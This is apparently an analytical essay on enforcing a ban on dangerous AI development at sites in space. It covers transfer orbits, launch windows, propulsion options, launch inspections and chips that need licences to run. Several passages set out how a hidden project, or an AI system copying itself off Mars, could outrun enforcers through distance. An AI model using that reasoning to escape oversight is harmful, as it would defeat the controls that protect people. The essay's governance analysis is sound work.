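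Parties to a ban could settle most of these questions before any project began. Each could agree that inspectors from the others may board any craft on its register, examine the craft's computers and disable them if they find forbidden work. The legal part of the decision would then take almost no time.

Enforcers might have to use force against a site that belongs to a state outside the ban. The Outer Space Treaty applies the UN Charter in space, and the Charter generally allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Governments would have to argue over whether a training run that has not yet harmed anyone justifies self-defence, and any permanent member could veto the council's approval.

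## How long the journey takes

Even if governments settled every legal question in a day, enforcers would still have to reach the site. The 9-month journey in the earlier examples is the standard trip to Mars. The same short calculation gives the travel time to every planet out to Neptune.

### The cheapest route

A spacecraft that has just left Earth is already moving around the Sun at about 30 km per second, because Earth is. To reach a planet farther from the Sun on the least fuel, it fires its engine to speed up in the direction it is already travelling. This stretches its path into an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at the near end and the planet's at the far end. The craft then coasts halfway around the Sun. This route is a Hohmann transfer, named after Walter Hohmann, the German engineer who described it in 1925.

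JPL's *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows*, a school lesson from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out the time for Mars. The ellipse is 1 + 1.52 AU long, and half of that is 1.26 AU. By Kepler's third law, a full lap takes 1.26^1.5 = 1.41 years, or 517 days, so half a lap takes 259. For a planet at a distance of *a* AU from the Sun:

transfer time in years = ½ × ((1 + *a*) ÷ 2)^1.5

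The formula treats the orbits as circles in a single plane. They aren't quite, but the error is small enough to ignore here.

| Place | Flight time | Time between launch windows | Flight time plus longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 3 days | no long wait | a few days |
| Mars | 259 days | 26 months | 2.8 years |
| Ceres | 1.3 years | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| Jupiter | 2.7 years | 13 months | 3.8 years |
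| Saturn | 6.1 years | 12 months | 7.1 years |
| Uranus | 16 years | 12 months | 17 years |
| Neptune | 31 years | 12 months | 32 years |

Neptune is about 6 times as far from the Sun as Jupiter, but the flight takes 11 times as long because the Sun's gravity slows the craft all the way out, from 41 km per second at the start to 1.4 km per second at Neptune's orbit.

As distance grows, the fuel needed rises much more slowly than the travel time. Engineers measure what an engine can do by its delta-v, the total change in speed it can produce. From low Earth orbit, a Hohmann transfer, the route that needs the least fuel, takes a delta-v of 6.3 km/s to reach Jupiter and 8.3 km/s to reach Neptune. With 8.8 km/s, a craft would be on a path out of the solar system and would pass Neptune after 13 years instead of 31. Anyone in a hurry would therefore use a faster route than a Hohmann transfer to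 reach the outer planets.

### Waiting for the planets

The planet has to be in the right place when the craft arrives. Mars moves 136 degrees round the Sun during the 259-day flight and the craft moves 180, so JPL's students calculate that Mars must be 44 degrees ahead of Earth at launch. Suitable dates fall within launch windows, which last a few weeks at most.

The time between launch windows depends on how quickly Earth laps the other planet. Online Astronomy eText's *Orbital Motions* gives Earth's daily motion as 0.986 degrees and Mars's as 0.524, so Earth gains 0.462 degrees a day and laps Mars every 780 days. Neptune moves so slowly that Earth laps it every 367 days.

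Mars therefore has the shortest flight of any planet in the table but the longest wait to launch. If evidence of a project arrived on a random date, enforcers would wait 13 months on average before starting a flight of eight and a half months. In the worst case, they would wait 26 months and reach Mars almost three years after receiving the evidence. The worst-case total for Ceres is slightly shorter, even though the flight takes nearly twice as long.

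By the same arithmetic, a crew would also have to wait at Mars for about 15 months until Earth was in position for the return, and the whole trip would take 32 months. False alarms would therefore be very expensive if enforcers sent people, which is a good reason to send machines.

A craft can leave outside its launch window if it carries more fuel, but the extra fuel needed rises steeply once the window has passed. Missing a window can also make the trip longer. New Horizons, NASA's Pluto probe, launched in January 2006, in time to swing past Jupiter and gain speed, and reached Pluto in July 2015. According to NASA's *New Horizons* (2005), the mission's press kit, a launch in February 2007 would have been too late for the Jupiter flyby, and the probe would have arrived in 2019 at the earliest. Launching about a year later would have delayed its arrival by at least three and a half years.

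### What real missions took

| Place | Passed without stopping | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | – | Perseverance, 203 days |
| Ceres | – | Dawn, 7.4 years, including 14 months at another asteroid |
| Jupiter | New Horizons, 13 months | Juno, 4.9 years; Europa Clipper, 5.5 (due in 2030); Galileo, 6.1; ESA's Juice, 8.2 (due in 2031) |
| Saturn | Voyager 1, 3.2 years | Cassini, 6.7 years |
| Uranus | Voyager 2, 8.4 years | none |
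| Neptune | Voyager 2, 12 years | none |

New Horizons is the best guide to what a chemical rocket can do when speed matters most. NASA expected it to cover the distance to the Moon in nine hours, compared with three days for the Apollo crews. It crossed Neptune's orbit after 8.6 years, though Neptune was elsewhere, and passed Pluto after 9.5 years.

All the craft that stopped at Jupiter took longer than the 2.7 years of a Hohmann transfer. They were too heavy for their rockets to send there directly, so they picked up speed from other planets on the way. According to NASA's *Trajectories*, a craft that passes behind a moving planet takes a little of the planet's orbital momentum, and so leaves faster, relative to the Sun, than it arrived. Cassini passed Venus twice, then Earth and Jupiter, before it reached Saturn.

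These detours save fuel but usually lengthen the trip. Online Astronomy eText's *The Planets* says they often make it far too long for a human crew. They also need more than two planets to be in the right places, so good opportunities are rarer than ordinary launch windows. The alignment that Voyager 2 used to visit all four giant planets comes about once every 175 years. Enforcers with a large enough rocket would skip the detours, in which case 2.7 years is a fair estimate of how long a heavy craft would take to reach Jupiter and stop there.

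### Passing a site or stopping there

Stopping takes fuel, and a craft has to carry that fuel for the whole journey. Simulation Curriculum's *The Next Pluto Mission* works through the standard rocket equation for New Horizons:

delta-v = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

New Horizons weighed 400 kg empty and carried 78 kg of fuel. With an exhaust speed of 2.2 km/s, it could change its speed by 2.2 × ln(478 ÷ 400), or about 0.39 km/s, but it passed Pluto at 14 km/s. To lose all that speed with the same engines, it would have had to weigh about 230 tonnes at launch, 40% as much as the fully fuelled rocket that carried it. HeroX's *Flying by Pluto could be the first step* reports that the mission's team estimated it would need 1,000 times the fuel, presumably with better engines. Will Grundy, a scientist on the mission, said in Astronomy's *New Horizons is about to pass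 Pluto at 9 miles per second* (2015) that a heavier craft would have needed either a much larger rocket or a much longer flight.

A craft that flies past the site without stopping has little time to inspect it. At 14 km/s, it would spend four hours within 100,000 km. It could photograph buildings, measure waste heat and listen for radio signals, but sending back the results might be slow. New Horizons needed 16 months to send all its data from Pluto, according to Drake (2015), although the first sharp images were due within a day or so. An inspection craft could also send its most useful pictures first.

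A passing craft could also destroy a site by hitting it. At 14 km/s, a craft as heavy as New Horizons carries the energy of about 11 tonnes of TNT. NASA has twice shown that a spacecraft can steer itself into a small target at high speed, when Deep Impact struck a comet in 2005 and DART struck a 150-metre asteroid in 2022. A data centre deep inside a moon would probably survive the impact. The impact would also kill any staff nearby, and nobody could check first whether the alarm was false. Under the timing test, a project counts as stopped only when enforcers have confirmed it, so a second craft would have to follow and look. A second craft did this for DART, flying past about three minutes after the impact.

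Enforcers who stop can do much more. They can search the site, talk to the staff, count the chips, and remove them or cut the power. If the project turns out to be innocent, they can leave it alone or install monitoring equipment. Stopping would therefore normally be worth some delay.

Pluto makes stopping look harder than it is at the giant planets, because its gravity is so weak. An engine changes a craft's energy more when the craft is moving fast, and a craft falling close to Jupiter moves very fast indeed. If *v* is its speed relative to the planet before it starts to fall, and *e* is the planet's escape speed at the point where it fires its engine, then the smallest burn that will keep it in orbit is:

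burn = √(*e*² + *v*²) − *e*

At Jupiter's cloud tops *e* is 59.5 km/s, so a craft arriving at 17 km/s needs to slow by only about 2.5 km/s. The next table applies this to a craft that leaves low Earth orbit at the Sun's escape speed, which takes the 8.8 km/s of delta-v mentioned above.

| Place | Flight time | Speed on arrival | Burn needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 70 days | 20 km/s | 16 km/s |
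| Ceres | 5.7 months | 20 km/s | 20 km/s |
| Jupiter | 1.1 years | 17 km/s | 2.5 km/s |
| Saturn | 2.5 years | 14 km/s | 2.6 km/s |
| Uranus | 6.8 years | 10 km/s | 2.4 km/s |
| Neptune | 13 years | 9 km/s | 1.5 km/s |

Chemical rockets could in principle put a craft into orbit round any of the giant planets in less than half the Hohmann time. No space agency has tried it, because it would take a very large rocket to deliver a small payload, and scientists can wait for a slower craft. These times cover only the trip to a long, looping orbit that skims the planet's clouds. The craft might need many more months of manoeuvres to reach a site on one of the moons.

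There is no such shortcut at Mars or Ceres. The Martian atmosphere could do some of the braking, as it does for every lander, but a craft arriving at 20 km/s would carry about 15 times as much energy per kilogram as Perseverance did. Ceres has almost no atmosphere and very little gravity, so the engine would have to do all the braking. The same is true of any small asteroid, and of a data centre in its own orbit round the Sun. Enforcers could reach these places in a few months if they only flew past, but the trip would take much longer if they had to stop.

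### Faster engines

A better engine could run for the whole trip instead of a few minutes. The craft would accelerate to the midpoint, turn round and brake for the second half:

time = 2 × √(distance ÷ acceleration)

At a thousandth of Earth's gravity (0.0098 metres per second squared), a craft would take 185 days to reach Jupiter at its nearest, 4.2 AU away, and 16 months to reach Neptune at its nearest. It could leave on almost any date, because it would not need the planets to line up. The formula ignores the Sun's gravity, which at Earth's distance is more than half as strong as the craft's thrust, so it is only a rough guide for Mars.

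The difficulty is the delta-v, which equals the acceleration multiplied by the time. The 185-day trip to Jupiter needs about 157 km/s, 14 times as much as the fast chemical flight in the last table would need to get there and stop.

Whether an engine can supply this depends mostly on its exhaust speed. Nuclear-thermal engines heat hydrogen in a reactor and blow it out of a nozzle. Nuclear-electric engines use a reactor to generate electricity, which drives charged gas out at much higher speed. The chemical and nuclear exhaust speeds below correspond to performance figures in Orrerie's *Nuclear Thermal and Electric Propulsion* (2026). The fusion figure is roughly what designers hope for.

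| Engine | Exhaust speed | Delta-v if 80% of the craft is fuel | Starting mass for each tonne delivered, at 157 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4.5 km/s | 7 km/s | over a quadrillion tonnes |
| Nuclear-thermal | 8.8 km/s | 14 km/s | about 50 million tonnes |
| Nuclear-electric | 29–69 km/s | 47–111 km/s | 210 to 10 tonnes |
| Fusion (proposed) | 100 km/s or more | 160 km/s or more | under 5 tonnes |

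Only the last two are remotely practical for this trip. Nuclear-thermal engines would still be useful for shorter trips, since they combine high thrust with about twice the exhaust speed of chemical engines. DARPA's *Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations* gives their thrust-to-weight ratio as about 10,000 times that of electric engines. Nuclear Engineering International reports that nuclear propulsion could cut the flight to Mars from nine months to four or five.

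Nuclear-electric engines have enough exhaust speed for the 185-day trip but far too little power. Accelerating one tonne at a thousandth of Earth's gravity with an exhaust speed of 69 km/s takes about 340 kilowatts in the exhaust, or 560 kilowatts of electricity if the engine is 60% efficient. According to NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom*, the agency's planned reactor craft, Freedom, will weigh 12 tonnes, so its 20-kilowatt reactor will supply only 1.7 kilowatts per tonne. Even the 40-kilowatt reactor that NASA set as a target in 2022 would supply only about 7 kilowatts per tonne of reactor. To make the trip, a craft would need a reactor at least 80 times lighter than that target for the same power, even if it carried nothing else.

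Today's electric engines produce correspondingly little thrust. Freedom's 12-kilowatt thruster should produce about 0.6 newtons, roughly the weight of a tennis ball. That would give a 12-tonne craft 1/200 of the acceleration assumed above. A year of continuous thrust would change the craft's speed by about 1.6 km/s.

Fusion engines might supply both the exhaust speed and the power needed, but nobody has built a fusion reactor that could run a spacecraft. Princeton Satellite Systems has proposed one that it estimated could put a tonne into orbit round Pluto in about four years. That is less than half the 9.5 years New Horizons took to fly past Pluto, but still much longer than the 16 months it would take to reach Neptune by accelerating and braking at a thousandth of Earth's gravity. Very capable AI might speed up the development of such engines, but enforcers under a ban could use only the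 AI that the ban allowed.

### Nuclear propulsion in late 2026

DRACO, an American programme that ended in 2025, was the most ambitious recent attempt at a nuclear-thermal rocket. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started it in 2020 with $10 million, and NASA joined in 2023 to develop the engine. The agencies planned to test it in orbit in 2027. According to Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025), DARPA ended the programme partly because launches had become so cheap that a more efficient engine no longer seemed worth the cost of development.

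This reasoning works better for cargo than for enforcement. Cheap launches let enforcers send more fuel, but a chemical engine gains only about 10 km/s of delta-v each time the starting mass rises tenfold. Enforcers might therefore want a nuclear engine even if it made no commercial sense. Work on the technology continues on a smaller scale. Nuclear Engineering International's *NASA tests nuclear space tech* reports that NASA's Space Nuclear Propulsion Office is leading this work, with partners including the reactor company BWXT.

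In 2025, Machi reported in *Proposed NASA Budget Zeros Out Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Tech* that NASA's proposed budget would cancel research on both nuclear-thermal and nuclear-electric propulsion. But in March 2026, NASA announced that it would fly a nuclear-electric spacecraft called Freedom to Mars, where it will release a capsule carrying three small helicopters.

Freedom will take roughly a year to reach Mars, over three months longer than a Hohmann transfer, according to Anglia Ruskin University's *Nasa bets big on nuclear to cut journey times to Mars*. Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026) explains that the ground crew will start the reactor after the craft leaves Earth orbit, run it for a while to collect data, and shut it down. Solar panels will then power the cruise to Mars, and the reactor will restart only after the capsule has left. As of late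 November, engineers had not decided how long the reactor would run or how much power the nuclear module would produce. Tähdet ja avaruus' *Nasan ydinreaktoria käyttävä luotain jää sangen vaatimattomaksi* calls the probe quite modest.

That criticism of Freedom's speed is fair, but the spacecraft is not meant to be fast. If it works, NASA will have shown that it can license and launch a reactor and start it in deep space, which any faster nuclear craft would need first. For the next decade or so, enforcers should probably plan on chemical rockets.

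### Building a craft or keeping one ready

All these times are counted from launch. If enforcers have no suitable craft when the alarm is raised, they must build one, which usually takes space agencies years.

| Craft | From approval or first design work to launch |
|---|---|
| Clementine (Moon) | 22 months |
| Space Reactor-1 Freedom (Mars) | 33 months, if it launches on time |
| New Horizons (Pluto) | about 5 years |
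| Juno (Jupiter) | about 6 years |
| Europa Clipper (Jupiter) | about 9 years |
| Juice (Jupiter) | about 11 years |

The two quickest both used technology from earlier programmes. Clementine, a small American military probe of 1994, used sensors from missile defence research. Freedom's main body is a module that NASA had already ordered for Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon that it suspended in March 2026. The head of the programme says this module made a 2028 launch possible, according to New Space Economy's *NASA's Space Reactor-1 Freedom* (2026). Space Daily's *NASA's plan to put a nuclear reactor on a Mars-bound spacecraft* (2026) notes that a nuclear craft of this kind would normally take about a decade. In an emergency, governments could spend more and test less, but a craft that failed halfway to Saturn would leave no time for a second attempt.

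A craft in storage could leave much sooner. In September 2023, the US Space Force ran an exercise called Victus Nox in which a company launched a small satellite 27 hours after receiving the order. That satellite went only to low Earth orbit, on a small rocket. An expedition to Jupiter would need a far larger rocket, and perhaps several more to carry its fuel. Still, if enforcers paid to keep these rockets ready, there is no obvious reason why preparation should take more than a few weeks.

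The European Space Agency plans to launch Comet Interceptor around the end of the decade without knowing which comet it will visit. The craft will wait about 1.5 million km from Earth, possibly for years, until astronomers find a suitable target. An enforcement craft could wait there too, or much closer to the places it might have to visit.

Keeping a craft in reserve has drawbacks besides its price. Its designers have to guess the target, and a craft built to land on Mars would be useless at an airless asteroid. Its equipment also ages. According to the New Horizons press kit, that spacecraft's nuclear battery was expected to supply about 240 watts early in the flight and 200 at Pluto, a loss of a sixth. A battery of that type loses power just as quickly in a warehouse.

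How much it helps to have a craft ready depends on the destination. A trip to the Moon takes three days, so almost all the delay would come from building the craft, and even one built as quickly as Clementine would arrive after an 18-month project had finished. For Mars, the benefit also depends on when the next launch window opens. If enforcers had just missed a window, they could spend 22 of the 26 months before the next one building a craft without delaying its arrival, but if the next window were a month away, only a craft already in storage could use it. For Neptune, saving five years of construction would still leave a flight of about 13 years.

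## Where enforcement from Earth arrives too late

A craft waiting at Earth saves enforcers years of construction, but they still have to find the project, decide what to do and make the trip. The three cases below apply the full timing test, one for each value of P. They assume that M is zero, so enforcers have to stop the project before it reaches the danger threshold. The detection and decision times are illustrative. They are longer for the slower projects because a project with few chips leaves less evidence, and governments tend to take longer to decide when they have years to spare.

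### A 3-month project

Suppose P is 3 months. Enforcers detect the project after 1 month, and decision, preparation and action on site take 1 month in total. The time left for travel is:

3 − 1 − 1 = 1 month

That is plenty for Earth orbit and for the Moon, which is about 3 days away. A chemical rocket that was still moving at 5 km/s after escaping Earth's gravity would cover 13 million km in 30 days. Including braking to a stop at the end, the trip would need a delta-v of 9.3 km/s. That distance is 34 times the distance to the Moon, but less than a quarter of the way to Mars at its nearest, about 56 million km.

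Mars is far out of reach in 30 days. Even when Mars is nearest to Earth, a craft that accelerated for half the trip and braked for the other half would need about 86 km/s of delta-v to arrive in that time. With an exhaust speed of 100 km/s, it would also need about 1.7 kilowatts of exhaust power per kilogram of total mass. The fusion engine described below would supply less than half of that per kilogram of engine, before counting the fuel and the rest of the craft.

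### An 18-month project

If P is 18 months, detection takes 6 months, and the other steps take 4 months, enforcers have 8 months (243 days) to travel. The standard flight to Mars takes 259 days, so they would arrive 16 days late even if a launch window opened on the day they were ready.

A faster route could easily save 16 days, since Perseverance took only 203 days to reach Mars. In *3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship*, Kingdon (2025) calculates that a refuelled Starship could get there in 90 days if it left on 30 April 2033 or 15 July 2035. No other 90-day flight would need as little propellant until 2048. A crewed ship would first need 15 refuelling flights, which would take about a month at the rate SpaceX launched its smaller Falcon 9 rockets in late 2024. To return, the crew would need propellant made on Mars, and they might have to rely on the settlers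 they had come to inspect to make it.

These flight times may be optimistic. SpaceX is aiming for 140 days in 2029, 90 in 2033 and 80 in 2035, but the flights modeled in *About feasibility of SpaceX's human exploration Mars mission scenario with Starship* take over 30 days longer than those targets in every launch window. Still, a flight of 125 days would be well within the 243-day limit.

The bigger problem is the launch date. With a 203-day flight, enforcers can afford to wait 40 days for a window. If each window lasts three weeks and they come every 780 days, the chance that one is open or about to open in time is:

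(40 + 21) ÷ 780 = 8%

A 125-day flight raises the chance of arriving in time to 18%, and a 90-day flight raises it to 22%. Even with the fastest of these rockets, enforcers would be late almost four times out of five.

NASA's twin ESCAPADE probes also launched when Earth and Mars were in the wrong positions for a direct trip. They left on 13 November 2025 and spent a year looping around a point 1.5 million km from Earth. According to *ESCAPADE Probes* (David, 2026), they were due to swing back past Earth in November 2026 and reach Mars the following September. NASA (2026) describes the swing past Earth as a manoeuvre that none of its spacecraft had flown before. The manoeuvre let the probes launch outside the window, but the whole trip will still take 22 months, and enforcers would have 8.

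### A 10-year project

If P is 10 years, detection takes 2 and the other steps take 1, 7 years are left for travel. Jupiter and everything nearer are comfortably within reach. Saturn is also within reach, since Cassini took 6.7 years and a Hohmann transfer takes 6.1. With a Hohmann transfer, enforcers could wait up to 11 months for a launch window, which would be long enough on nearly any date. A large enough chemical rocket could reach Saturn in 2.5 years, leaving much more room for error.

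A Hohmann transfer to Uranus takes 16 years. Planners had meant to shorten the trip by swinging past Jupiter, but according to AAS Nova's *Who Needs Jupiter?* (2026), that required a launch in 2031 or 2032, which now looks unlikely. Jupiter and Uranus return to the same alignment only about every 14 years. A team led by Amy Simon of NASA has proposed reaching Uranus in 13 years with a solar-powered electric engine that would push the craft for the first few AU and then drop away.

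Starship might do much better. *Starship as an Enabling Option for a Uranus Flagship Mission* (Gochenaur, Gentgen and de Weck, 2025) finds that Starship could deliver nearly 6 tonnes to Uranus in 7 years after seven refuelling launches. The spacecraft would have to brake by passing through the planet's atmosphere, a technique called aerocapture. If it braked with its engine instead, the trip would take a little under 9 years.

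A 7-year flight to Uranus would use up the whole allowance, leaving no time to wait for a launch window or reach a site on one of the moons. In the mission designs in the *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2025), the craft's first orbit takes 120 days, so the last part of the journey could add months. Uranus is therefore marginal at best, and Neptune, about 13 years away on a fast chemical flight, is too far.

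### Results for each region

The next table compares chemical rockets with the Direct Fusion Drive, a faster fusion rocket under development at Princeton. Kezerashvili (2021), in *Exploration of the solar system and beyond using a thermonuclear fusion drive*, calculates that it could reach Mars in 120 days and Psyche, a large asteroid in the main belt, in 250 days. The trip to Saturn would take 714 to 959 days, depending on the payload. The trip to Haumea, a dwarf planet that would be 36.5 AU from the Sun at arrival, would take 6.1 years. These times, which all include stopping, suggest about 4 years for Uranus and 5 for Neptune.

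"In time" means enforcers would succeed even after an average wait for a launch window. "Marginal" means they would need a lucky launch date, an untested manoeuvre or a few days saved elsewhere. They would use chemical rockets for Earth orbit and the Moon in any case.

| Place | Chemical, P = 3 months | Chemical, P = 18 months | Chemical, P = 10 years | Fusion, P = 3 months | Fusion, P = 18 months | Fusion, P = 10 years |
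|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | In time | In time | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| Moon | In time | In time | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| Mars | Too late | Marginal | In time | Too late | Marginal | In time |
| Asteroid belt | Too late | Too late | In time | Too late | Marginal | In time |
| Jupiter | Too late | Too late | In time | Too late | Too late | In time |
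| Saturn | Too late | Too late | In time | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Uranus | Too late | Too late | Marginal | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Neptune | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | In time |

The fusion engine makes no difference against a 3-month project and little against an 18-month one, where it would reach Psyche a week too late. A quicker decision to launch could make up that week. Against a 10-year project, the engine would extend the enforcers' reach to about 43 AU, well beyond Neptune, if it can be built. *Feasibility study of a mission to Sedna* (Ancona, Kezerashvili and Longo, 2025) lists plasma stability, heat and years of radiation exposure among the unsolved problems.

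Sedna, a dwarf planet that stays at least about 76 AU from the Sun, would be too far for enforcement to arrive in time, even with the fusion engine. Ancona and colleagues estimate that a craft using that engine would take about 10 years to get there and stop. A solar sail, which is pushed by sunlight and carries no engine, could arrive in 7 years but would fly past.

Enforcers using chemical rockets could also arrive sooner if they were willing to fly past a site or hit it. They could pass Ceres after 5.7 months, in time to strike an 18-month project and have a second craft check the result.

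### Which delay matters most

The table below changes one input at a time and shows how early or late enforcers would arrive. It starts from a 259-day flight to Mars and the 13-year flight to Uranus that Simon's team proposed, with no wait for a launch window. The two margins compare the enforcers' arrival with the time a system on Mars might need to send a 2-terabyte copy of itself, and with the time it might need to build up its industry if its machinery doubled every month.

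| Change | Mars, P = 3 months | Mars, P = 18 months | Uranus, P = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 months late | 16 days late | 6 years late |
| Detection takes half as long | 7 months late | 2.5 months early | 5 years late |
| Detection takes twice as long | 8.5 months late | 6.5 months late | 8 years late |
| Enforcers have just missed a launch window | 33 months late | 26 months late | 7 years late |
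| Fusion engine | 3 months late | 4 months early | about 3 years early |
| Margin of 7.4 days | 7 months late | 9 days late | 6 years late |
| Margin of 13 months | 5.5 months early | 12.5 months early | 5 years late |

At Mars, the launch window matters most because the wait for one can last 26 months, longer than the whole of P for an 18-month project. Faster engines shorten the flight but do not remove the wait unless they are powerful enough for a ship to leave on almost any date. Kezerashvili's 120-day flight is also timed to the planets' positions, leaving about 67 days before Earth passes between Mars and the Sun.

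At Uranus, the engine matters most, because the flight takes longer than all the other steps combined. Missing a launch window adds only a year, unless the plan relies on a gravity assist from Jupiter.

The enforcers could stop the 3-month project in time only with the 13-month margin. Even if they found the project on its first day and needed no time to decide, prepare or act, they would have just 91 days, one day more than Kingdon's fastest flight takes. A margin that long would also help a great deal in the other Mars case, but they could not safely plan on it.

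Detection after the work begins can save at most the time it now takes, which is 1 month, 6 months or 2 years in these cases. Detecting the shipment can save far more. Suppose the chips and the enforcers both need a time T to reach the site, the work starts as soon as the chips arrive, and enforcers recognise the cargo at a time *x* after its launch. Then D is *x* − T, and the timing test becomes:

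(*x* − T) + other steps + T < P

T cancels out, so the distance no longer matters. Enforcers would have to recognise the cargo within 2 months of its launch for the 3-month project, 14 months for the 18-month project and 9 years for the 10-year project.

This result does not hold at Mars because of launch windows. If the chips left in one window and the enforcers missed that window, the next would open about 26 months later, too late to stop an 18-month project. The enforcers would have only a few weeks to recognise the cargo and follow it. For Saturn, they would get another launch window every year.

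Luck in detection also matters more at longer distances. Suppose enforcers detected 10-year projects at random times, after 2 years on average. With a Hohmann transfer to Jupiter, they could act in time on evidence that arrived in the first 6.3 years, and would catch 96% of projects. For Saturn, the evidence would have to arrive in the first 2.9 years, and they would catch only 77%.

### Would a fast project win on Earth anyway?

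A project that is fast enough will finish before enforcers arrive, even if they are only a city away. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether AI could automate AI research and produce extremely powerful systems within a few months, and suggests that companies might want to do this in secret.

This objection is correct if P is shorter than D + R on Earth. In the 18-month case, detection and the other steps take 10 months before any travel. Enforcers that slow would lose to a 9-month project anywhere. But they would stop a 12-month project on Earth and miss the same project on Mars. With their 10 months of delays and no wait for a launch window, these are the shortest projects they could stop:

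| Place | P must be longer than |
|---|---|
| Earth | 10 months |
| Mars | 18.5 months |
| Ceres | 26 months |
| Jupiter | 3.5 years |
| Saturn | 6.9 years |

Between the figures for Earth and a given place, the outcome depends only on distance. The three values of P are so far apart that most of this range falls between them.

The objection holds generally only if hidden projects start very close to the danger threshold or AI can improve itself quickly with few chips. Enforcers would also have to miss the chips being shipped to the site. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons why such a project might not stay secret, including foreign spies, employees who talk and the difficulty of hiding so much computing and electricity. An outpost with a small staff might have fewer leaks, but electricity would be harder to get there. Even the 6-month project with 500,000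 chips and an excellent stolen model would need 340,000 tonnes of solar panels at Saturn. Unless builders could make panels on site or needed very few chips, the fastest projects would probably be on or near Earth, where enforcers have the shortest journeys.

### Would slow development solve the problem?

The opposite objection is that a hidden project would have so few chips that enforcers would not need to hurry. If the project needed more than a decade, as *AI 2040* estimates, chemical rockets could reach it in time anywhere out to Saturn. This argument is sound but incomplete, and it is the best reason to think that a ban could extend well beyond the Moon.

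However, P has to stay long for the whole journey. Suppose enforcers launch toward Saturn three years into a 10-year project, on a Hohmann transfer that arrives 9.1 years into the project. At the four-year mark, the builders receive by radio a stolen model that is halfway to top-expert AI. By the earlier formula, 24% of the 10 years of work remains, so they finish at 6.4 years. The enforcers can't speed up mid-flight, so they arrive 2.7 years too late. The 2.5-year chemical flight would have arrived at 5.5 years, in time to stop the project. So if enforcers can take a faster route, they should, even when the slow one seems good enough.

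The objection therefore holds only if governments start the ban before AI can do much of its own research, keep better algorithms and stolen models away from the project for years, and nobody finds a method that needs only a handful of chips. The coalition also has to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. In the Saturn example, enforcers would arrive nine years after the project started. If the agreement collapsed during the journey, the craft would keep flying, but there might be nobody left with the authority to give it orders.

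### Other stars

Enforcement from Earth would come too late at other stars, since even the nearest is 4.2 light-years away. Evidence of a project there would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and an order to stop it would take another 4.2 years to get there. In the 10-year case, detection adds 2 years and the other steps add 1, bringing the total to over 11 years, so even a radio signal would be too late for all three values of P. A craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 42 years for the trip alone. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for distant galaxies, where news of a violation could take millions of years to arrive, and argues that enforcement has to be local.

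## Stopping a project without a long journey

Enforcers who set out from Earth would reach many projects beyond the Moon too late, but they could stop some of them without travelling there. They could keep the chips from leaving Earth, make the chips need a regular signal to keep working, or try to destroy them with a beam. They could also put people, craft or monitoring equipment near possible sites in advance, so the long journey would be over before any project began.

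### Inspecting launches

The easiest time to stop a shipment of chips is before the rocket takes off. Only about a dozen countries have put satellites into orbit on their own rockets. Inspectors at their launch sites could watch the packing, count the chips and seal the hold. They would have to check the cargo itself, not just a list of its contents, because a full Starship carries 150 tonnes, and servers for 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unsupervised, weigh only about 256 kg.

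If each inspection took a team three days, two teams could check all 145 Starship launches a year that American regulators have approved or cleared. The thousands of launches a year that SpaceX eventually wants would need several dozen teams, which would still cost much less than an expedition to Jupiter.

Existing law does not provide for this. The Registration Convention, which Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) lists among the companion treaties to the Outer Space Treaty, requires states to tell the United Nations what they have launched and its general function, but they can do so after the launch. National licences are a better starting point. *Space governance problem profile* explains that the FCC already licenses satellite constellations and their radio frequencies in the United States. A government could make a cargo inspection a condition of such a licence.

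Inspectors would also know what to look for if someone had tracked the chips since they were made. Scher and Thiergart recommend this tracking and count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. Secret data centres would be harder to find, since a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so a cluster with the same computing power gets harder to detect by its electricity use.

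These checks lose much of their value once people make chips away from Earth. A settlement would first have to import the machinery, which inspectors would almost certainly notice, since one of ASML's most advanced machines for printing circuits weighs well over 100 tonnes. But once settlers could build such machines themselves, nothing suspicious would need to leave Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a hypothetical country that slowly and quietly builds up mines and factories in space, then uses them to expand there quickly.

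Inspectors could follow the chip industry to new factories. A plant on Mars would add only one to the 20 or so they already had to watch, but inspectors would have to live there, and the settlement would have to let them in.

### Chips that need permission to run

Launch inspection also does little to stop someone from diverting chips to forbidden work after they leave Earth legally. Enforcers could guard against this with expiring access keys, like those The Space Review suggests for embargoes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this offline licensing. Each key unlocks a set amount of computing. Once a chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its owner gets another key.

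*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission, so nobody has to find the chip to shut it down. Petrie points out that no one can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in an unknown place with no internet connection. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits. A circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and tops up its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks a function the chip needs to work.

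Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so chips switched off for a six-year trip to Saturn would not work on arrival until the authority licensed them.

Light lag hardly matters, because the owner can request the next licence early enough for it to arrive before the chip's current one runs out.

| Licence lasts | Share of that time taken by request and reply, Mars at its farthest | The same, Neptune |
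|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 36% |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 5% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 1.2% |

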